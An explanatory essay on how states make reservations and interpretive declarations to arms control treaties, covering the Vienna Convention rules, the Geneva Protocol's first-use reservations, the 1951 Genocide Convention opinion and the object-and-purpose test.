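# Reservations, understandings and no-reservations clauses in arms control treaties

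## How states qualify their consent to a treaty

A state joining a treaty may try to limit its obligations by making a reservation, a statement that it will not apply a particular article or will apply it only in part. It can also issue an understanding, which explains how it reads a disputed phrase without changing the obligation. Governments have done one or the other with treaties on poison gas, nuclear weapons, landmines and incendiary bombs. A state that renounces a weapon but reserves the right to use it in some circumstances still has reason to store it and train with it, and its rivals must decide whether they want such a treaty partner. Some arms control treaties allow reservations, while others forbid them.

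The general rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which governments adopted in 1969 and which came into force in January 1980. The United Nations' record lists 119 parties. The United States signed the Convention in 1970 and has not ratified it, but even non-parties widely regard it as a statement of customary law, according to *The Vienna Convention Reservations Regime and the Convention on Discrimination Against Women* (1991). Article 4 limits the Convention to treaties that states conclude after it has come into force for them, so its rules apply to older treaties, such as the Geneva Protocol of 1925, only where those rules are also customary law.

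*Reservations to Treaties*, a report by the International Law Commission, the United Nations' standing panel of international lawyers, presents the Commission's Guide to Practice of August 2011. The Guide is a long set of guidelines and commentaries on making, answering and judging reservations. It does not bind states. In a draft introduction, the International Law Commission (2011) called it a "toolbox", in which some guidelines repeat rules that every state must follow anyway and others are only recommendations.

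### Joining a treaty

A government signs a treaty to approve the text and to show that it means to join. Signature alone can bind the state if the negotiators agree, but in arms control a state usually consents to be bound later, by ratifying the treaty after any approval its own law requires. In the meantime, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges the signatory not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose (its essential aims). A state that never signed can often join in one step, by accession. Whether it ratifies or accedes, the state sends a formal document to the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the original text and tells the other states who has joined and on what terms.

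A state may make a reservation at any of these moments. If it makes one when signing a treaty that still needs ratification, Article 23 requires it to confirm the reservation in writing when it ratifies. Otherwise the reservation lapses.

### Reservations and the statements that resemble them

Article 2(1)(d) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a reservation as a unilateral statement, "however phrased or named", by which a state joining a treaty purports "to exclude or to modify the legal effect of certain provisions" as they apply to itself (FCDO, 1980). A statement's title therefore doesn't determine whether it is a reservation. Under the guidelines reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011), that depends on the legal effect the state is trying to produce, judged by the ordinary meaning of the statement's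 words, read together with the treaty.

An interpretive declaration only specifies or clarifies what a provision means. For example, a state might declare, under a treaty that limits each party to 100 missile launchers, that it does not count launchers without a guidance unit. If the treaty leaves "launcher" undefined, the state has offered an interpretation. If the treaty defines launchers to include those without guidance units, the same declaration removes part of the obligation and is a disguised reservation. The distinction can be hard to apply, because a state that wants the benefit of a reservation will naturally claim that the text was unclear.

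A state can issue an interpretive declaration at any time unless the treaty sets limits, but it can make a reservation only when joining the treaty. Other parties' silence eventually counts as acceptance of a reservation, whereas under the Guide silence alone does not imply approval of an interpretive declaration. Where a treaty prohibits reservations to some or all of its provisions, a statement about those provisions is presumed under the Guide not to be a reservation. Other parties can rebut the presumption by pointing to the statement's legal effect, and may announce that they will treat it as a reservation. If a state makes its consent conditional on its own interpretation, the rules for reservations apply from the start.

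A statement can look harmless and still be a reservation. If a state undertakes to destroy its surplus launchers by a method other than the prescribed one, because it considers the two equivalent, the Guide classes that as a reservation. A state that only tells the other parties which ministry will supervise the destruction has not made a reservation, because the statement changes no rights or obligations between them.

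In the United States, the President can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present have consented, and the Senate often attaches reservations, understandings and declarations (RUDs) to its consent. In an understanding, the Senate states how the United States interprets a provision. The label does not determine the statement's legal effect internationally, so an understanding may turn out to be an interpretive declaration or a disguised reservation. A ratification condition binds the President, for instance to report to Congress every year, and other parties may never receive it. A condition that is not communicated to them cannot operate as a reservation, because Article 23 requires a state to communicate its reservations in writing.

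An opt-out declaration relies on a clause in the treaty, such as one that lets a new party postpone the launcher cap for up to five years. If a state makes the declaration when it joins, and the clause expressly allows it to exclude a provision, the Guide calls the declaration a reservation authorised by the treaty. Under Article 20(1), the other parties do not need to accept such a reservation unless the treaty requires it. In practice, it differs from an ordinary reservation because the parties agreed beforehand which obligation a state may suspend, and often for how long.

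A state that signs a bilateral treaty and then announces a change to its terms has in effect asked the other side to renegotiate. The Guide does not treat such an announcement as a reservation. But if one side offers an interpretation of the treaty and the other accepts it, that interpretation becomes authoritative.

### The default rules

For a long time European governments held that a reservation needed the consent of all the other participants. Under this rule, the Dutch government refused Britain's signature of the 1899 Hague convention on maritime warfare because it came with a reservation that the other signatories had not seen. Latin American states developed a looser system and wrote it into a convention at Havana in 1928. Under that convention, a reservation took effect between the state that made it and any state that accepted it, and each could invoke it against the other. The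 Vienna Convention is much closer to the Havana system than to the European one.

Under Article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the reservations a state may make depend first on the treaty's text. If the treaty is silent, a state may make any reservation compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, a test that the International Court of Justice laid down for the Genocide Convention in 1951. Some treaties expressly allow reservations that meet the same test. Others prohibit reservations completely, or only to named articles or in certain categories. A treaty can get much the same result by listing the few reservations it permits. Article 309 of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention bars all reservations except those that other articles expressly allow. Under the International Law Commission's Guide to Practice, reservations that a partial prohibition does not cover must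 still be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Other parties cannot make an impermissible reservation valid by accepting it, and lawyers disagree about whether the state that made it is then bound by the treaty without the reservation.

Articles 20 and 21 cover how other parties respond to a reservation. A party can accept it expressly, or by raising no objection within twelve months of being notified or by the date it joins the treaty, whichever is later. A party can also object. Under the Convention, the treaty still comes into force between the objecting and reserving states unless the objecting state "definitely" expresses the intention that it should not.

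Article 20(2) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes an exception that matters for arms control. If a treaty has a limited number of negotiating states, and each consented on the basis that all would apply the whole treaty, every party must accept a reservation, so a single objection keeps the reserving state out of the treaty.

### A cap of 100 launchers, with 20 reserved

Suppose a treaty with many parties caps each at 100 launchers and does not mention reservations. State A joins but reserves the right to keep 20 more for coastal defence. Assume this reservation is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, though in practice some state would surely dispute that. State B accepts the reservation. State C objects but does not refuse treaty relations with A. State D objects and refuses them.

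| Pair | Position on A's reservation | What each owes the other |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B accepts | At most 100 launchers, plus up to 20 for coastal defence |
| A and C | C objects, treaty relations continue | At most 100 launchers; the cap does not cover 20 more for coastal defence |
| A and D | D objects and refuses treaty relations | Nothing under the treaty |
| B and C, B and D, C and D | A's reservation has no effect between them | At most 100 launchers |

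Between A and B, the reservation works both ways. A may hold 120 launchers, and so may B as far as A is concerned, if the additional 20 guard B's coast. In practice B cannot use this freedom, because any launcher above 100 would breach the limit it still owes C and D. Under the Guide, a reservation also leaves the other parties' duties unchanged where an obligation is unsuited to reciprocal treatment. If a general arms cap is an obligation of that type, B owes even A the full limit of 100. Either way, only A ends up with more launchers. A fifth party that says nothing for twelve months is in the same position as B.

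The line for A and C has the same numbers as the line for A and B, even though C objected, because under Article 21(3) the provisions that the reservation concerns "do not apply as between the two States to the extent of the reservation". A's reservation covers 20 coastal launchers, so the cap is lifted only for those. In *Reservations to Treaties*, Pellet, who was the Commission's special rapporteur for the Guide, and Müller call the provision "rather obscure" and quote an American delegate at the Vienna conference who found it puzzling.

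Under the Guide, accepting and objecting have different effects when a reservation replaces a treaty rule with a new one. Suppose A's reservation replaces the treaty's cap, for its 20 coastal launchers, with a promise that they will carry only missiles with a range below 100 kilometres. A then has a treaty obligation to B, which accepted the reservation, to respect that limit. C's objection means that neither the original cap nor the range limit applies to these launchers between A and C. The other articles, such as those on inspections, still apply between them.

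D has made the strongest protest and gets the least from A. A no longer owes D even the basic limit of 100, and D loses any right it would have had to inspect A's launchers. D still cannot build more than 100 itself, because it owes that limit to B and C. D may benefit from A's obligation to B to stay within 120, but it has no claim under the treaty if A exceeds that ceiling.

Under Article 20(4)(c), A's consent takes effect only once at least one other state has accepted the reservation. If every party had objected as C did, A would not be in the treaty. Pellet and Müller base much of their case on this difference between acceptance and objection. However, the United Nations Secretary-General, as depositary of many treaties, does not wait for an acceptance. Pakistan acceded to the convention against the financing of terrorism in June 2009 with reservations to three articles, and two days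 later the depositary announced that the convention would enter into force for Pakistan on 17 July. The Secretary-General explains that a depositary should not pass judgement and that each party can draw its own legal conclusions.

The exception for small treaties would change the whole table. If A, B, C and D were the only negotiating states, and each had agreed to 100 because the other three did, C's mild objection would be enough to exclude A. A cap among four rivals is close to the situation Article 20(2) was written for, unlike a ban open to every state.

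### Changing a reservation, and the reasons not to make one

A can withdraw its reservation in writing at any time, without any other party's consent. Under Article 22, the withdrawal takes effect towards each party when that party receives notice. A must then observe the unmodified limit of 100 towards B and C, and, on the Guide's reading, the treaty also comes into force between A and D. A can follow the same procedure to cut the reserved number from 20 to 5. The Guide treats raising it to 30 as a late reservation, which a single opposing party can block, leaving the figure at 20. C may also withdraw its objection, and the Guide then presumes that C accepts the reservation, but B can never withdraw its acceptance.

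The law is generous to states that make reservations, yet reservations are fairly rare. *Treaty Reservations and the Economics of Article 21 (1)*, by Parisi and Ševčenko, attributes this to reciprocity. Without it, states would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Every state would reserve whatever suited it, and all would be left with a fragmented treaty. With reciprocity, an exemption automatically extends to the other side, so a state often gains nothing by asking for one. The paper's example is extradition, where no state knows in advance whether it will be requesting a fugitive or surrendering one.

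The argument depends on that symmetry, as they acknowledge. Where states enter a treaty from different positions and can see beforehand how it will burden them, Parisi and Ševčenko expect each state to reserve as much as it can, and they think the treaty will erode unless its text excludes reservations. Their work is theoretical and does not test this on arms control, but the launcher cap suggests that reciprocity is weak there. If B is landlocked, it has no use for a right to 20 coastal launchers. Even with a long coast, B could not use the right without breaking its promise to C and D. So A has little reason to fear that B will use the same exemption against it.

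## The Geneva Protocol of 1925: a ban on gas that reservations reduced to a ban on first use

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war. It has no article on reservations, and roughly forty of the states that joined it made one. Most of these reservations said that the state would observe the ban until an enemy, or an enemy's ally, broke it. The Protocol's own wording had already gone much of the way toward reducing a ban on use to a ban on first use, so the common criticism that the reservations did this is only partly fair.

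### One promise, made "as between themselves"

Diplomats wrote the Protocol at a conference on the arms trade in Geneva in May and June 1925. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Geneva Protocol*, the American delegation wanted to ban the export of gases for use in war, France suggested a protocol against using them, and Poland proposed adding bacteriological weapons. The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) explains that the export ban ran into difficulties because the chemicals had ordinary industrial uses and because small states without a chemical industry feared losing any means of retaliation while the large producers kept theirs. The delegates were therefore already considering retaliation before any state made a reservation, and they did not restrict production or stockpiling.

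In the Protocol's single operative undertaking, the parties accept the existing prohibition on gas, extend it to germ warfare, and "agree to be bound as between themselves". Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, reads those last words as making the Protocol a contract among its parties. On this reading, a party owes nothing under the Protocol to a state that has not joined, a colony or an insurgent group, and it may reply in kind if an opponent uses gas. The reservations would then only have emphasised what the text already provided.

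### What the French reservation added

France ratified first, in May 1926, and attached a statement with two clauses. One limited its promise to states that had signed, ratified or acceded to the Protocol. The other declared that the Protocol would "ipso facto cease to be binding" towards any enemy state whose armed forces or allies failed to respect the prohibitions. The Soviet Union, Britain, several Commonwealth countries and Belgium followed with similar reservations. The Netherlands kept a right to retaliate, but only with chemical weapons.

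In *Banning Poison Gas and Germ Warfare*, Bunn (1969), a former general counsel of the American arms control agency, compared the French clauses with the obligations France would have had without them. The table applies that analysis to France at war and covers only its obligations under the Protocol.

| France's enemy | Without the reservation | With the reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Has neither signed nor joined the Protocol | France owes it nothing | France owes it nothing |
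| Is a party and uses gas against France | France may suspend its promise, because a serious breach releases the injured party | The promise lapses automatically |
| Is a party and has not used gas, but its ally has used it against a third country | France must still not use gas against this enemy | France is free to use gas against this enemy |

Only the last line shows a real change. Bunn's example is a Japanese gas attack on China before the fall of France in 1940. The reservation would have freed France to use gas against Germany, Japan's ally, even though Japan was not a party and France would not have been the victim. Bunn therefore considered the retaliation clause a true reservation only where it extended to allies. Bunn thought the party-only clause had no legal effect and probably was not a reservation.

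Zanders and Bunn agree that a victim could retaliate even without a reservation, though Zanders derives this from the Protocol's wording and Bunn from the general law on breach. The extension to allies still mattered, because the great powers expected to fight in coalitions. Bunn thought that in a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, governments would treat the retaliation clause as applying to every ally on both sides, including countries such as Italy that had never made the reservation. One ally's gas attack could then end the protection of all the others. The French lawyer Henri Meyrowitz, whom Bunn quotes, saw an advantage in this, because allies who stood to suffer for one member's gas attack would press that member not to launch it.

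Bunn found no formal objection to any of the reservations. States that joined after France did so with notice of the French reservation, and accepted it by joining. Acceptance was less clear for states that had already ratified when a later reservation arrived. Italy, for example, ratified without a reservation on 3 April 1928, two days before the Soviet Union ratified with one. Bunn concluded that Italy had accepted the Soviet reservation by silence, since it had not objected to the nearly identical French one. This argument would have been harder to make under the older European rule that every participant must consent to a reservation.

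Bunn cites conditions that the law of reprisals would still impose on a state released from the Protocol: the enemy must have broken the law first, the victim must have tried lawful means of stopping the violation, there must be no reasonable hope that it will stop, and the response must be proportionate. Bunn also argued that by the late 1960s a ban on first use had become customary law binding every state. If so, the party-only clause no longer had any effect, because France could not start a gas war even against a state outside the Protocol.

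### Stockpiles kept for retaliation

The Protocol never prohibited making or storing gas, and the reservations confirmed a lawful use for stockpiles. To prepare for an enemy's breach, a government could manufacture gas, train troops with it and plan for its use, and other parties had no ground under the treaty to complain.

Britain and France used this freedom at the start of the Second World War, when they said they would observe the Protocol if Germany did. Germany made a matching promise. Major F. J. Brown, whose study of wartime papers Bunn relies on, judged that fear of German retaliation was the main thing that kept Britain from using gas. These conditional promises depended on the threat of retaliation, which required a stockpile of gas.

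The United States reached a position close to the French reservation without joining the Protocol. In February 1942 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, opposed any declaration that the country would comply, apparently because he doubted that it was ready to retaliate. By June 1943 it was better prepared, and President Roosevelt declared that it would not use gas first and promised "full and swift retaliation in kind" against any enemy that did. Because the United States had a chemical arsenal without being a party to the Protocol, its case is evidence against attributing too much of what states built to the reservations.

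Brown attributed Germany's lack of readiness for gas warfare partly to the Versailles Treaty, which had forbidden it to manufacture or import poison gas. He also thought the interwar treaties gave military leaders who disliked gas an excuse not to prepare for it. Both effects are hard to measure, but in Brown's account the manufacturing ban restricted Germany's arsenal directly, while the ban on use affected preparations only through leaders' attitudes.

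The absence of a reservation also proves little about a state's conduct. Italy made no reservation, yet it used poison gas in its war against Ethiopia.

### The American reservation of 1975

The United States signed the Protocol in 1925, but opponents including the Army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry turned the Senate against it, and President Truman eventually withdrew it from the Senate. President Nixon resubmitted it in August 1970. Secretary of State William Rogers had recommended a reservation allowing retaliation with gas if an enemy or its allies broke the Protocol, and that part of his recommendation met little opposition.

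The dispute was over tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. The administration said the Protocol did not cover them. William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, told the President that many of its members wanted to ratify without "restrictive understandings". The treaty stalled for more than three years.

In December 1974, President Ford's administration got around the disagreement by keeping its interpretation but renouncing some uses as national policy. It renounced the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation around American bases, and the first use of riot-control agents, except for defensive purposes such as rescuing downed aircrew. The committee asked whether a later President could widen those exceptions. Fred Iklé, the director of the arms control agency, answered that there was no formal legal barrier, but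 that the Senate's consent depended on the policy and that abandoning it could have "extremely grave political repercussions". The U.S. Department of State records that the Senate then approved the Protocol unanimously.

Ford ratified on 22 January 1975, and the United States deposited its instrument with France on 10 April. Its reservation is narrower than the French one. The Protocol ceases to bind the United States only "as regards use of chemical agents", and only towards an enemy state that breaks the prohibitions or whose allies do. The United States kept no right to retaliate with germ weapons. It had deposited its ratification of the Biological Weapons Convention on 26 March.

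### Rights to use weapons that a state may not possess

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons in all circumstances. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which excludes reservations to its articles, does the same for chemical weapons. As Zanders points out, each party makes these commitments separately, so an enemy's violation does not release it. A party to both conventions that keeps the French retaliation clause therefore has a right under the Protocol to retaliate with weapons that the conventions forbid it to own.

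Soon after the conflict, in November 1991, Britain gave up its retaliation clause, but only for the agents, weapons and means of delivery that the Biological Weapons Convention covers. It kept the right to retaliate with gas until 2002. Canada had taken the same first step three months earlier and gave up the rest of its reservations in 1999.

For a state that is party to both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, the surviving reservations have no lawful application, and it could withdraw them without losing any military option. But a reservation could matter again if the state left one of the conventions, because it would still be a party to the Protocol on the old terms. States that are not party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, such as North Korea, which has not signed it, and Israel, which has signed but not ratified it, have no duty under that convention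 to give up their chemical weapons, so the right to retaliate with gas does not conflict with one.

### Who has withdrawn, and who has not

The dates below come from the U.S. Department of State, which used the French depositary's archive as it stood in September 2002, and from a 2004 United Nations report for the changes later that year.

| Year | Reservations withdrawn |
|---|---|
| 1972 | Ireland |
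| 1986 | Australia |
| 1989 | New Zealand |
| 1990 | Mongolia, Czechoslovakia |
| 1991 | Romania, Chile, Bulgaria; Canada and Britain for biological weapons only |
| 1992 | Spain |
| 1995 | Netherlands |
| 1996 | South Africa, France |
| 1997 | Belgium |
| 1999 | Estonia; Canada (the remainder) |
| 2001 | Russia |
| 2002 | Portugal; Britain (the remainder); South Korea in part |

That makes eighteen complete withdrawals. Nine came before 1993, so the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot explain them all. The most came in 1991, when the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention first jointly called for reservations to be withdrawn.

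The number of states that ever made a retaliation reservation is less certain. An American list from about late 1991, reproduced in FAS's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating*, marks 37. Seven of these, including Singapore and Botswana, are former colonies that the compilers treated as inheriting a parent state's ratification, and the French archive does not list them as parties. Adding Ireland, which had already withdrawn its reservation, and twelve more states that the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geneva Protocol* page lists as reserving parties to the remaining 30 gives 43. This total is probably a little high, since the American list marks Syria only for a statement about Israel.

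NTI names 23 states that still have reservations, in an undated list on a page archived in April 2026. A Swiss government list from July 2020, *Protocole concernant la prohibition d'emploi à la guerre de gaz asphyxiants* (1925), marks only 18, and two of those, Australia and Britain, had withdrawn their reservations years before. The other sixteen are on both lists: Algeria, Angola, Bangladesh, India, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Kuwait, Libya, Nigeria, North Korea, Papua New Guinea, South Korea, Syria, the United States and Vietnam. China is among the seven that only NTI lists. The best estimate is therefore between 15 and 23 states, out of the 147 parties that The Trench counted in June 2025.

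Calls to withdraw reservations have become routine. According to a national paper submitted to the OPCW, the organisation that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, every review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1991 up to the time of the paper had included one in its final document by consensus, so reserving states accepted the wording too. UN Geneva (2006) reported that some parties at the 2006 conference wanted immediate withdrawal. The UN General Assembly makes the same appeal, most recently in *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2024), which passed by 181 votes to none, with two abstentions. When the Assembly's First Committee voted on the text, the United Nations recorded Israel and the United States as the two abstaining states.

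There has been little response since 2002. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating* lists only two changes between October 2022 and June 2026, the accessions of Honduras and Andorra, both without reservations. The database does not show older parties' reservations, so it could have missed a withdrawal, but none of these records gives a withdrawal date after December 2002.

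## The Genocide Convention and the object-and-purpose test

No government formally objected to the reservations to the Geneva Protocol, so nobody had to decide what effect an objection would have. The question became urgent in 1950, after governments objected to reservations to the Genocide Convention. The International Court of Justice answered the following year that a state may make a reservation if it is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. This test now governs most treaties without a reservations clause, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The judges devised it for a humanitarian convention from which, in their view, no state sought an advantage for itself. The test is harder to apply to arms control, where rivals give up weapons on condition that the others do too.

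### When every party had to agree

*Dissenting Opinion of Judges Guerrero, Sir Arnold McNair, Read, Hsu Mo* (1951) traces the older rule to a dispute over the opium convention of 1925. Austria signed the convention with a reservation rejecting some of its controls, and governments disagreed about whether Austria needed the other parties' consent. The Council of the League of Nations referred the question to a committee of lawyers. The committee concluded that all the contracting parties must accept a reservation, just as they would have had to if it had been proposed during the negotiations, and that without their acceptance both the reservation and the signature were void. The Council adopted this conclusion in June 1927.

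The procedure was slow. Hungary acceded to the Slavery Convention with reservations in April 1927, and in August 1930 fourteen states had still not replied. The United Nations Secretary-General nevertheless continued the League's practice, under which any one existing party could keep a state out of a treaty by objecting. When the United States attached a reservation to its membership of the World Health Organization, he waited until the World Health Assembly had unanimously accepted the ratification before announcing that the country had joined.

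### Eighteen reservations

The UN General Assembly approved the Genocide Convention unanimously on 9 December 1948, with 56 states voting. The text has no article on reservations. The Secretary-General's 1947 draft had left a blank for a possible article, the United States asked the drafters to omit such an article, and a drafting committee saw no need for reservations. But a week before the final vote, several delegations announced that their governments could join only with reservations.

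By the end of 1950 the Secretary-General had received eighteen reservations to the Genocide Convention from eight states, most of them the Soviet Union and its allies. All eight made a reservation to Article IX, which allows any party to a dispute about the Convention to take it to the International Court of Justice. Some of the other reservations concerned the immunity of officials, extradition, the jurisdiction of national courts, or the clause on colonies. No state made a reservation to the prohibition of genocide itself.

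Other governments objected, and the Secretary-General had to know whether to count the disputed ratifications towards the twenty the Convention needed to come into force. On 16 November 1950 the General Assembly asked the Court whether a state could be a party while maintaining a reservation that some parties accepted and others rejected. If so, it asked where the state stood with each group, and whether states that had not yet ratified could object. It also asked the International Law Commission to study reservations in general. According to the United Nations record of the committee debate, the French delegate regretted that the sponsors of the request had dropped the idea that drafters should write a procedure for reservations into the treaty itself.

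### Seven votes to five

The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion on Reservations to the Convention on Genocide* (28 May 1951) held, by seven votes to five, that a state whose reservation has drawn objections from some parties but not others can be a party to the Convention if the reservation is compatible with the Convention's object and purpose. If the reservation is incompatible, the state cannot be a party.

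The majority agreed that no state can be bound by a reservation without its consent. They also accepted that keeping a treaty whole was valuable in principle, but denied that this had ever become a rule requiring every party to accept a reservation. They found that objections to reservations had been too rare to establish such a rule. The League's report of 1927 had at most started an administrative practice, and Latin American members of the United Nations followed a different one.

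The judges then asked what the drafters had wanted. The General Assembly had settled the text by a series of majority votes, so an outvoted state might need a reservation in order to join at all. Delegates had announced reservations before the final vote, and the majority inferred a shared understanding that some were allowed. The Convention's humanitarian purpose mattered more. The judges wrote that the parties had only a common interest, so nobody could speak of "a perfect contractual balance between rights and duties". The drafters must have wanted as many parties as possible, and could hardly have meant one objection to a minor reservation to exclude a state. But they would not have sacrificed the Convention's aim merely to gain members. The object and purpose therefore limited both the freedom to make reservations and the freedom to object to them.

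Each party was to apply this test for itself. A party that found a reservation incompatible could regard the reserving state as outside the Convention, while another that found it compatible could regard the same state as a party. An objection from a state that had signed but not ratified was provisional and would take effect only when that state ratified. An objection from a state that had not signed had no effect.

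### The case for unanimity

In a joint opinion, four of the dissenters argued that the League's committee had stated existing law in 1927 and that the drafters of the Genocide Convention had worked on that basis. The drafters knew they could list permitted reservations in the text, as other conventions did, but did not do so. During the debate in December 1948, the drafters' rapporteur had warned that a government making reservations could not be a party unless the others accepted them, expressly or tacitly.

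Guerrero and colleagues also doubted that the test could work. It required states to sort the articles into major and minor ones, and the judges could not tell whether the Convention's object and purpose was only to repress genocide or also included the enforcement articles, which states were reserving against. The majority had suggested that parties could bring disagreements to the Court under Article IX, but all eight reserving states had made reservations to that article. If the twentieth ratification carried a disputed reservation, some governments would consider the Convention in force and others would not. The four judges preferred losing a state that insisted on its reservation to admitting it against the wishes of parties that had accepted the whole Convention.

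The dissenters probably had the better argument on the law as it stood in 1951. They could point to cases in which governments had followed the unanimity rule, while the majority cited none in which anyone had applied its test. Their position is less persuasive as policy, because the unanimity rule gave every party a veto over even a trivial reservation.

The fifth dissenter, Alejandro Alvarez, opposed any reservations to conventions of this kind. He recommended shorter treaties limited to essentials, and expected governments to sign them without reservations, as they had signed the United Nations Charter, rather than conspicuously stay out.

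### From one convention to all treaties

The majority had limited their answer to the Genocide Convention. The International Law Commission at first thought the test unsuitable for treaties in general, and adopted it only in 1962, as the number of states grew. Roberto Ago, a member of the Commission, argued in its debate that one could usually separate a treaty's essential clauses, which did not normally allow reservations, from less important ones. In 1969 governments put the test into Article 19(c) of the Vienna Convention, as the default for treaties whose own terms do not settle whether a reservation is allowed.

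The Court assumed that the Genocide Convention would not come into force between a reserving state and an objecting one unless they agreed otherwise. The Vienna Convention reversed that presumption. It kept the unanimity rule only for the small treaties covered by Article 20(2) and for any treaty whose drafters choose it.

### What makes a reservation incompatible

The Vienna Convention does not define incompatibility, but Guideline 3.1.5 of the Guide to Practice, as reproduced by the Centre for International Law, does. Under the guideline, a reservation is incompatible if it affects an essential element on which the treaty's "general tenour" depends, in a way that impairs the treaty's raison d'être, or reason for existing. The International Law Commission (2007) explained these terms in its commentary on a draft with almost the same wording, and Pellet notes that the Commission regards its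 commentaries as an integral part of the Guide.

An essential element may be a rule, a right or an obligation, and it need not correspond to a single article. In a treaty that caps each party at 100 launchers, the cap is plainly essential. A clause on the format of annual reports probably is not, although the duty to report might be.

The general tenour is the balance of rights and obligations that makes up the treaty's substance, or the general idea behind it. The drafters had trouble translating the French *économie générale* and tried "framework", "structure" and "thrust" before settling on "tenour". They wanted states to judge the element's importance within the whole treaty. For the launcher cap, the relevant fact is that each party accepted a limit of 100 because the others did.

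The last condition is that the reservation damages the treaty. The Commission chose "impair" over the stronger "vitiate", so a reservation need not make the treaty pointless. If one state reserves the right to 300 extra launchers, the damage is obvious. With 20 extra launchers for coastal defence, it depends on what the cap is for. Twenty is a serious exception if the parties wanted equal forces, but may not be if they wanted to prevent a massed attack by land. Some members of the Commission thought the definition would allow too many reservations. Most members answered that every reservation changes a treaty's effect, so a very broad idea of object and purpose would leave states unable to make any.

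The Guide says to identify a treaty's object and purpose from its terms in their context, especially the title and preamble. It also allows use of the negotiating record, the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty and, where appropriate, their later practice. The International Court of Justice has at different times relied on a title, a preamble, an opening article that set a goal, or the structure of the whole text. The International Law Commission doubts that this amounts to a method, and admits that the Court forms a considerably subjective general impression. The object and purpose may also develop as parties gain experience of a treaty.

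### Criticisms of the test

Scholars who have tried to make the test precise have had little success. Buffard and Zemanek proposed forming a first view of a treaty's object and purpose from its title, its preamble and any articles that set out a programme, then checking that view against the rest of the text. They tried this on five treaties or groups of treaties and reported that in four they could not identify the object and purpose simply and objectively. In a footnote, the Commission raises the further problem that several reservations might each be harmless but together gut the treaty.

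The Commission defends its guideline on the grounds that some subjectivity is normal in law and that the guideline only "indicates a direction". It added more specific guidelines for common problems, such as vague reservations and reservations that protect national law. The defence is fair for extreme cases, since a party to a weapons ban clearly cannot reserve the right to build the weapon. It doesn't help much with the cases states argue about, which tend to involve verification, exceptions for particular uses, or national security. Drafters can help by stating the treaty's purpose in a separate article.

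A second weakness is that each party judges reservations for itself, starting with the state that wants the reservation. The 1951 majority conceded that the resulting disagreements were a real disadvantage, and relied on the parties' common duty to apply the same criterion in good faith. Under the Guide, courts and treaty monitoring bodies may also assess a reservation, but only a body that can make binding decisions can settle the matter for the parties to a dispute. In its report for 2011, the International Law Commission described two further remedies. One is an informal "reservations dialogue", in which other states ask for reasons and press for a narrower text. The other, in Pellet's original proposal, was a panel of ten government experts whose solutions states could agree in advance to treat as compulsory. Some Commission members doubted the need for a panel. The reserving state can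 keep its reservation where no court or panel has jurisdiction, as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has no clause sending disputes to a court.

Governments often do not object to a reservation, whether from indifference or reluctance to offend an ally, and after twelve months the law treats them as having accepted it. The University of Birmingham's *From Rwanda to Sudan* counts about 16 remaining reservations to Article IX of the Genocide Convention and about 12 states that have objected to them, out of some 150 parties.

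Legally, other parties' silence cannot make an impermissible reservation valid. If it could, the International Law Commission (2010) reasoned, two parties would in effect be changing the treaty between themselves on a point essential to its purpose, which Article 41 of the Vienna Convention forbids. A state that failed to object could therefore still contest the reservation years later. Some lawyers disagree, holding that in practice only the other parties' reactions determine whether a reservation is allowed. The Commission's position is sound in principle, but if nobody contests the reservation, the reserving state goes on acting as though it were valid.

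### Two arms control treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 does not mention reservations. It predates the Vienna Convention, so Article 19(c) applies to it only as customary law. Under that rule, a state without nuclear weapons clearly could not join and reserve the right to acquire them, nor could a nuclear-armed party reserve the right to give them away.

Suppose a nuclear-armed state had made a reservation excluding Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges the parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The treaty's title mentions only non-proliferation, which suggests that disarmament is secondary. But the preamble includes disarmament, and the negotiating history shows that states without nuclear weapons wanted it in return for forgoing them. Under the Guide, it also matters how far a treaty's rights and obligations depend on one another. On balance the reservation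 would be incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose, but only because the treaty is a bargain. The 1951 majority argued for tolerating reservations to the Genocide Convention because that treaty involved no bargain.

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates exports and other transfers of conventional arms, includes the test in its text. Article 25 allows reservations unless they are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Under Article 1, in the official print from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs (2014), the object is to set high common standards for the arms trade and to prevent illicit trade and the diversion of arms. The purposes include peace, less human suffering and greater confidence among the parties.

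The United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* record lists 118 parties and no statement labelled a reservation. The closest is Kazakhstan's declaration, made when it acceded in December 2017, that the Russian word for "diversion" in Article 13(2) "shall be understood" to mean illegal diversion. The declaration applies "notwithstanding Article 28", which makes the treaty's six language versions equally authentic.

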